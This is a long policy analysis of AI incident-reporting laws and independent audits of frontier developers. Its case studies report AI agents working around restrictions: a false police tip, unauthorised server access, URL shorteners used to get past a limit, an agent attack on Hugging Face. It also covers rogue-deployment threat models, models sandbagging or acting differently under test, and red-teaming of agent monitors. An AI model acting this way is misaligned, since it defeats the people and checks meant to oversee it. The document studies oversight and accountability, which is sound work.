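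| Definition | False police tip | Running commands on a server | Using URL shorteners to get past a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No. Nobody was hurt, and the model deceived the police, not its developer | No, because nobody was hurt | No, unless it involved deception that showed materially greater catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois, once in force | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no |
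| EU, narrow reading | No | No, without physical damage | No |
| EU, Commission's reading | No | Only if the breach was serious | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably no, unless it counts as loss of control | Possibly, as loss of control | Probably no |
| Moran's bill | Doubtful, since the instructions did not forbid forms | Probably, as unauthorised access to a system | Probably, as an attempt to circumvent a safeguard |

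The tip is also a test case for Moran's near-miss clause, which applies when only luck or someone else's conduct prevented an event that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. The police spam filter that stopped the tip was luck from Anthropic's point of view. But one false tip probably would not meet the bill's standard of serious risk, even if it had sent detectives after an innocent person.

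It may be reasonable not to tell a national authority about every bogus form, but the pattern matters more. Anthropic found that most of the behaviours were forms of what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A supervisor would want to know about that tendency even if no single case deserved a report. The Institute for Law & AI's proposal for California, a quarterly report on each category of catastrophic risk, would suit such patterns better than a duty to report individual events.

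Neither California's law nor the two federal bills would have required Anthropic to tell the police department about the tip. Their ordinary reports go to a state or federal agency, and the duty in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act to alert law enforcement applies only when danger is imminent. Anthropic chose to tell the police, and said it had also notified every other government agency involved and briefed the White House.

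### Slow detection

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The total delay therefore had two parts:

72 days to detect + 9 days to report = 81 days

The police called the delay "unacceptable", but the legal deadlines limit only the time between discovery and reporting. If the tip had been reportable, California's 15 days would have run until 13 October, and Moran's seven days until 5 October. A 72-hour limit that started on the day of discovery would have expired on 1 October, and meeting it would have shortened the total delay from 81 days to 75. The 72 days before discovery would not have broken any of these deadlines, however long that period had lasted.

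When the deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery, the rule can reward a developer for checking less often. Suppose one developer reviews its test logs every night and another reviews them twice a year. The first finds and reports more incidents, which makes it look worse. The second can comply fully while reporting incidents that happened up to six months earlier.

A developer can be careful and still detect an incident late. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a scan of about 141,000 cybersecurity test transcripts found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed some transcripts, and Anthropic didn't discover a fourth case, from January, until August, when it was gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that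 a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Under the federal bills, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred. This stops a company from treating an obvious incident as unconfirmed for weeks, but it doesn't require the company to read its logs. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage wilful blindness. OpenAI made a similar request for mandatory monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Officials would have to decide what is reasonable, but they could start with a simple rule, such as a fixed number of days to review the logs of any test with internet access.

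An easier improvement would be to require reports to include both the date an incident happened and the date the developer discovered it. California's law and the FRONTIER Act require the first date and Moran's bill requires the second, but none of them expressly requires both. An authority could use the gap between the dates to see which companies are slow to notice their own incidents.

### What aviation's experience shows

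Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near misses, which grew out of a failure to share a warning between airlines. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

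The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details and warns the aviation authorities and industry about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, pays for the system but does not run it. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must still report accidents to investigators.

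The system has collected more than two million reports, so confidentiality and protection from penalties can persuade people to report. The system's effect on accidents is harder to establish. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but airlines also gained better simulators, ground-proximity warnings and collision-avoidance equipment. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't show how often a problem occurs.

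Incident reporting in aviation is an imperfect model for AI. A pilot who reports a personal mistake is one of hundreds of thousands, whereas an AI developer reports on itself and belongs to a very small group. Removing the developer's name from a report about an AI agent that attacked a well-known website would do little to hide which company was involved.

Moran's bill would also give companies more protection than aviation rules give pilots. No one could use a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that filed it, and no government could use its contents to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. These protections would cover disasters as well as near misses. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty, and a developer would remain liable if someone could prove the case from independent information.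 California could therefore still bring a suit like its case against OpenAI, but the two sides would probably spend months disputing which evidence came from the report.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office could go a little further by treating a developer as acting in good faith if it reports all its incidents. Fully protecting developers that report seems justified for near misses, which an authority might never hear about otherwise. It is harder to justify once people have been hurt, because victims and prosecutors then have a strong claim to the evidence.

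### Too few reports or too many

California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and the EU report on Hugging Face is a single case, so it is too early to judge either system by its numbers. Even then, a low count in California could mean that developers had few serious incidents, that they did not notice the ones they had, or that the definition excluded them.

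California's definition of a reportable incident is the most likely cause of under-reporting there, since even a successful cyberattack by an escaped agent may not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI would replace tests of harm and risk with events that anyone can observe, such as a model carrying out an autonomous cyberattack or circumventing its developer's controls. A company can tell whether such an event has occurred without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

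Broad definitions can produce too many reports. Moran's bill covers behaviour that suggests a model is attempting to circumvent safeguards, unless the only cause was a test designed to provoke it. If one in a million of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched contained such an attempt, the company would have to report 481 attempts, each within seven days of recognising it. The Commerce Department would then have to inform ten members of Congress of each one. Officials could easily miss a serious case among hundreds of trivial ones.

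The bill's capability clauses have a similar problem. They cover models that could materially speed up serious cyberattacks, and most new frontier models may soon fit that description. Immediate reports of actual attacks and thefts, and periodic summaries of lesser misbehaviour and new capabilities, would give officials most of the same information in a form they could use.

### Who else should know

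Companies have good reasons to keep parts of a report secret. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October cases, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A public description of how an agent escaped could also help another agent escape.

SB 53 restricts who can receive incident reports, as well as their publication. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California officials may share a report with the governor, lawmakers, relevant state agencies or the federal government, but not with rival developers whose models could fail in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, while Congress and the president would get an anonymised yearly summary, the first by January 2028.

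Other developers may need information about an incident more than anyone else does. The four cases in Anthropic's September assessment all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the open internet. Any other laboratory using that partner's tests would have wanted to know about the fault within days. The Institute for Law & AI recommends letting California send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability, which would warn them without publicly revealing how to exploit it.

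## How an independent audit of an AI developer works

An independent audit lets an outsider check what a developer reports about itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for the companies that train the most capable models. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from greater demand for audits. The paper still openly discusses what most audits would miss.

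### What counts as an audit

An auditor may use model evaluations, such as a test with hundreds of virology questions, and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model or safeguard to find a way through. But the auditor can't tell from a virology score whether anyone at the company read it before release. An audit may lead to certification, a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard.

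Internal reviewers may know more than any outsider, but they work for the company, which can promote or dismiss them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an external one by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by Claude, which is not very independent either because Claude is the company's own model.

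Accountants use some of these words differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) explains that a business audit checks whether statements and records are accurate, while "assurance" also examines the processes that produced them. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose check both the accuracy of the records and the processes behind them.

### Three questions for an auditor

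An auditor can check whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework requires a biological-weapons test before every release, the auditor compares the release dates with the test records.

Whether a company followed its own framework and whether it obeyed the law are separate questions, but they overlap in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. An auditor assessing compliance with SB 53 would also check whether the framework covers all ten required topics and whether the company justified any changes to it on time.

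An auditor who is asked whether a system is safe enough has to judge how likely serious harm is and how much risk is acceptable.

An auditor can agree with a developer on one question about a model and disagree on another, and a single verdict of "pass" would hide the disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

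### The stages of an audit

The auditor and the company first agree on which risks, models and parts of the organisation the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who correctly assesses the flagship chatbot may still misjudge the company if a riskier internal model falls outside the audit's scope. They want auditors to consider the company as a whole and to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

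The auditor then sets the criteria for judging the evidence, before seeing any results. If the company promises "appropriate" testing in its framework, the auditor has to decide at this point what counts as appropriate. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to define it as whatever the company did.

A contract sets the terms of access, including what the auditor may see, how to store it and who settles disputes. Sensitive material can stay on company premises or on monitored, company-issued laptops. The auditor's tests need protection too, since a company that sees the questions could train its model to pass them.

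Auditors gather evidence from documents, system logs, interviews and their own tests. A log made at the time is usually better evidence than a manager's recollection, but auditors may learn from interviews that staff routinely bypass the system that writes the log.

Next the auditor tests the company's controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or catch failures. Suppose the company has software that blocks the launch of any model without a recorded test result. The auditor can try to launch an untested model, then look for past cases where someone overrode the block. METR published one exercise of this kind in October 2026. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

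The company can correct factual errors in the draft findings, and the auditor records any remaining objections. If the company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. The published report should state the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning. The public may get a redacted version, while the board and sometimes a regulator read the full text.

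During follow-up, the auditor checks whether the company has fixed the problems. Brundage and colleagues also want the audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, such as when the company connects a model to new tools. They suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing major decisions as they happen, and using software to monitor settings that change daily.

### Four levels of assurance

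Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. In the table, black-box access means sending inputs to a model and seeing its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
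|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
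| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that undermine earlier findings | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
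| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can report only that nothing looked badly wrong. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't lying. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who deeply distrusts the company wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are extreme. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even against a well-funded company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

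They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, so large developers have little financial reason to refuse one. The demand on their safety staff's time may be a bigger burden.

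### Why asking the model questions is not enough

An auditor who can only query a model can't see how the company trained it, whether the training data contained the test questions, or what managers did with a bad result. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test, or deliberately underperform. The auditor can't even be sure that the model answering the queries is the one that customers or employees use.

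*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, so the paper's own experiments, which systematically vary the auditor's resources, are more informative.

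Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how many of the target model's internal layers each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was. The auditors had three tasks:

- estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers
- detecting when a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input, using 1,500 small classifiers
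- detecting lies told by four large language models

For the fairness task, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the model's internals. That access was decisive, however, for catching the dishonest developer. For lie detection, the first level of internal access brought most of the benefit, and deeper access sometimes made the auditor worse at spotting unfamiliar kinds of lies.

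So an auditor checking for discrimination may be able to use more queries instead of internal access, but one who suspects manipulation probably can't. The two tasks with the clearest results used toy models, and the experiments left out the logs and staff interviews that a human auditor might have.

Wider access also brings security risks. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an auditor holding several companies' secrets would be an obvious target.

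### Checking one claim

Suppose a company states: "We test every model for biological-weapon assistance before internal use." Each part of that sentence needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence at AAL-1 | Evidence at AAL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Every model" | The company's list of models and a signed statement that it is complete | Records accounting for the company's computing use, matched against the list to find missing training runs |
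| "Test for biological-weapon assistance" | The written test plan, the results for one model, and the auditor's own standard test of it | Full transcripts and scores; repeat tests on versions that don't refuse; specialists' views on whether the test measures real help; a search for test questions in the training data |
| "Before" | Dates on the test reports | Logs, protected against later editing, of when each test ended and when staff first used the model |
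| "Internal use" | The company's definition, and an interview with the manager responsible | Access records for all internal tools, interviews with researchers who use them, and an attempt to launch an untested model |

An AAL-2 auditor would probably check a sample. Say the company lists 200 model versions, of which 10 skipped the test, and the auditor picks 10 versions at random. The chance of missing every untested version is:

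(190/200) × (189/199) × ... × (181/191) ≈ 0.59

The auditor would wrongly conclude that all was well 59 percent of the time. With a sample of 50, the chance falls to about 5 percent. No sample, however large, can reveal a model that the company left off the list, so the auditor needs the computing records to find one.

A developer can make a false claim in good faith. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its chemical and biological safeguards, a classifier that screens for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so its managers could have honestly signed a statement that the safeguard was running throughout, and an AAL-1 auditor might well have accepted it.

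### What outside reviewers have found

Many of the detailed reviews published so far come from METR. In several of them, METR read a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little danger, and assessed whether the evidence supported the argument. In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by two Claude models was low, but thought that one of them could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss (METR 2025). In March 2026, METR saw the unredacted text of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other non-public material, and found weaknesses in several of the report's arguments (METR 2026).

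METR (2026) published a harsher review in May. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including METR's own evaluations, supported that conclusion. The review shows that an outside reviewer can find weaknesses in a developer's evidence without having the power to block a model.

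These reviews vary widely in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report, so it falls short even of AAL-1. METR had extensive non-public data for its November review.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot review of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR saw the models' raw written reasoning and non-public information about how each company used and monitored them. It assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust, and expected that to change within months.

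Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Their 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune (2026). Goyal and colleagues call it the only external investigation, but note that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. Six days is also very little time to investigate an incident in which thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

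Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to make such audits repeatable. Their prototype consists of a chart of who is responsible for each stage of building a system, interview questions for each of those people, a scoring guide and a report template. They applied it to a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. The prototype worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. But its designers ran the trials themselves, neither case involved a frontier developer, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The study suggests that ordinary organisations could use a standard procedure, but it does not show that the procedure would catch a developer determined to deceive its auditors.

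### Who pays, who chooses and who can end the audit

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient with it. Brundage and colleagues say that fees must never depend on the result, and that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company. They also want waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers. But an auditor with a fixed fee may still worry about losing next year's contract. In other industries, rules often treat a client as too important to an audit firm once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20 percent from each. To reduce this dependence, auditors could also work for other industries, or a public body could assign them and pay them from a levy on developers.

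METR depends on AI companies mainly for access. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it acknowledges that AI companies supply it with access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In the four-company pilot, any participant could withdraw without the public being told. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good relationships affected which redactions it contested. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't know whether a less dependent reviewer would have published more.

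The developers also choose their reviewers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. The trust had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

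Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Publication terms have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

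Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to people familiar with the negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised something similar. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. That might protect secrets, but it would make staff less willing to speak frankly to an auditor.

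Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing good efficiently.

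Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in dismissing the reviews. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic disclosed that it found one of its own security incidents while gathering records for METR. But a company can end such an arrangement just when the findings become serious. A legal duty to be audited would remove that option, and requiring auditors to report any withdrawal of access would at least make it public.

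### The lesson from financial auditing

Financial auditors have dealt with these problems for much longer than AI auditors have. They read confidential records and publish a conclusion that investors can use without seeing the records, which is roughly what AI auditors hope to do.

The system failed badly at Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, so it risked losing more than the audit fee if it challenged the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

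Audit failures continued after the rules became stricter. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion it had reported in bank accounts could not be found. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years. An auditor who accepts an AI developer's own list of models takes a similar risk, and has no outside party like a bank that can confirm the list.

AI auditors also lack an equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use to decide how to treat a debt or a sale. For example, they have no comparable rules for deciding how much help with a virus is too much for an AI system to give.

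### Auditing without an agreed standard of safety

Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors have no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria to audit against. Without such criteria, customers might take a certificate as proof of safety when it shows only that a company followed its own weak framework.

The objection is weaker when the auditor is checking facts. An auditor doesn't need a theory of acceptable risk to check whether a test took place before staff used a model, and METR didn't need an agreed safety threshold to see that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response. Auditors can also check whether a company complies with a statute if the statute is specific enough.

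Standards for the harder question are beginning to appear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. Outsiders can therefore compare frameworks on common terms, although the weights reflect the researchers' own judgement and a company may follow a good framework poorly. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Google DeepMind's chief executive had proposed in an essay that it be modelled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. If developers write the standard, though, it may end up close to what they already do.

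Until better standards exist, an auditor can give a firm answer on whether a company kept its promises, but only a reasoned opinion on whether its models are safe enough. The published report should put these findings under separate headings and state the level of assurance for each.

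## Laws that require audits, and what audit mandates have achieved

METR and the other outside reviewers could examine AI companies only because the companies agreed to it. A legislature can require companies to undergo audits. It can also regulate the auditors by deciding who may do the work and on what terms. Each kind of law is weak without the other, because a company required to hire an auditor may pick the least demanding one, and approving good auditors doesn't give companies a reason to hire them. In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring audits, and California passed two laws regulating auditors.

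### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA) requires yearly audits of large frontier developers. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call these audits a significant step beyond the other state laws. According to Cooley, the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer.

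The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an official analysis of a California bill, lists what the Illinois report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
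- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to apply them
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest they have
- the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. It must also send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

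The audit's review of safety practices can be only as strict as the company's own framework, so it will be most useful for companies that make specific promises.

The Act is also vague about how deep the audit must go. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these hardly exist yet for frontier AI, so a limited audit and a deep one could both satisfy the Act. A careful reader could still use the required account of methods and evidence to tell which kind was done.

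Cooley warns clients that audit reports may show regulators where to look, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A company that follows this advice might investigate its worst problems through its lawyers and then argue that the auditor cannot see the results. Illinois may have to settle that dispute early, because an auditor who sees only what the lawyers release can't assess internal controls well.

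### California's rules for auditors

California's legislators have tried several times to require audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. Earlier versions of two other bills, one on companion chatbots and one on AI in health care, also required audits. By July 2026 none of these requirements had become law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

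On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills that deal with the auditors instead, SB 813 and AB 1405, as CIO Dive reports. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells the agency to consider whether an applicant:

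- can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods
- employs people with enough technical expertise
- manages conflicts of interest
- is free of the assessed company's control

An IVO may charge a market-rate fee to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for conduct such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding that affect its independence.

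These rules address the right problems, but the agency will decide how strict they are. For example, the Act does not limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client, though the agency could.

SB 813 states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. An earlier version would have created a commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for meeting the law and another for substantially exceeding it. The final act dropped the commission and the standards. California will therefore define a good auditor in much more detail than a good AI system.

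California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The June 2026 text that CalMatters publishes gives the responsible agency until 1 January 2029 to put the registry online. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* analyses the July 2025 version, which defined a "covered audit" as one that another state statute required, so the bill did not itself require any audits.

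Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, a year before California's registry is due. So the first auditors in Illinois may well start work before California has designated any IVOs.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, uses the document's other name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and explains its four layers. Each company promises to:

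1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
2. give an internal team the job of checking those controls
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies and the administration's AI task force met on 3 December to set dates. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date is fixed for the auditors to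 finish.

Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. The company also writes those standards. Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control would pass if it worked as the company intended.

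The accord also doesn't define the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't say who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is plain from the accord's text. A company could have its controls assessed by the same consultants who designed them. The four layers also don't include any duty to publish the results or give them to the government.

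The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), so missing a date carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised developers' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that advertised an audit it never had might face a deception claim, like the one California has brought against OpenAI, but under consumer-protection law rather than the accord.

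The accord could still do some good. Under it, all six companies are to have an auditor a year before Illinois requires one, and it covers Nvidia, which is better known for its chips. The accord also acknowledges that legislators may eventually turn its measures into law. They would then need to know how the first round of audits went, and without published reports they would mostly have to ask the companies.

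### Auditors who work inside the company

The ASSURE Act, a proposal in California, would place auditors inside AI companies. With yearly audits, a company has months to tidy its records before each one, and a model that staff use internally can change many times between audits. On-site auditors could observe decisions as managers make them.

American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside large banks, but a permanent presence does not guarantee that they will catch problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. More than 100 federal examiners worked inside the bank at the time, but none in that unit. Resident auditors at an AI laboratory could similarly focus on the team behind the main chatbot and miss a danger developing in a research group they never visited. They may also come to see problems as the laboratory's staff do.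 Rotating the auditors and letting them choose which teams to visit would reduce both risks, although new auditors need time to learn how a laboratory works.

### What each instrument requires

The table sets the new measures beside two older audit mandates, New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's Digital Services Act.

| Instrument | Who must undergo an audit | Rules about the auditor | Who sees the results | Timing |
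|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AISMA | Large frontier developers, every year | Expertise; no specified conflicts of interest | State officials; the public, with redactions | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Criteria for designation as an IVO | No rule for audit results; IVOs report on their own methods | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registration and professional standards | Public list of auditors | Registry due by 1 January 2029 |
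| Joint Commitment | Six companies, by promise | "Independent", with no definition | A committee of the company's board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use covered hiring tools, every year | No part in making or using the tool | The public, in summary | Enforced since July 2023 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, every year | Limits on other work for the client, length of service and fees | EU and national officials; the public, with redactions | First reports published in late 2024 |

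No developer has yet undergone an audit under AISMA, so the evidence on audit mandates has to come from the older laws.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

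The core of the audit is a simple calculation. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is:

0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

Under a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer must publish the 0.70 but can keep using the tool. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a clean result does not show how the tool treats older or disabled applicants.

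Few employers have published the required audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

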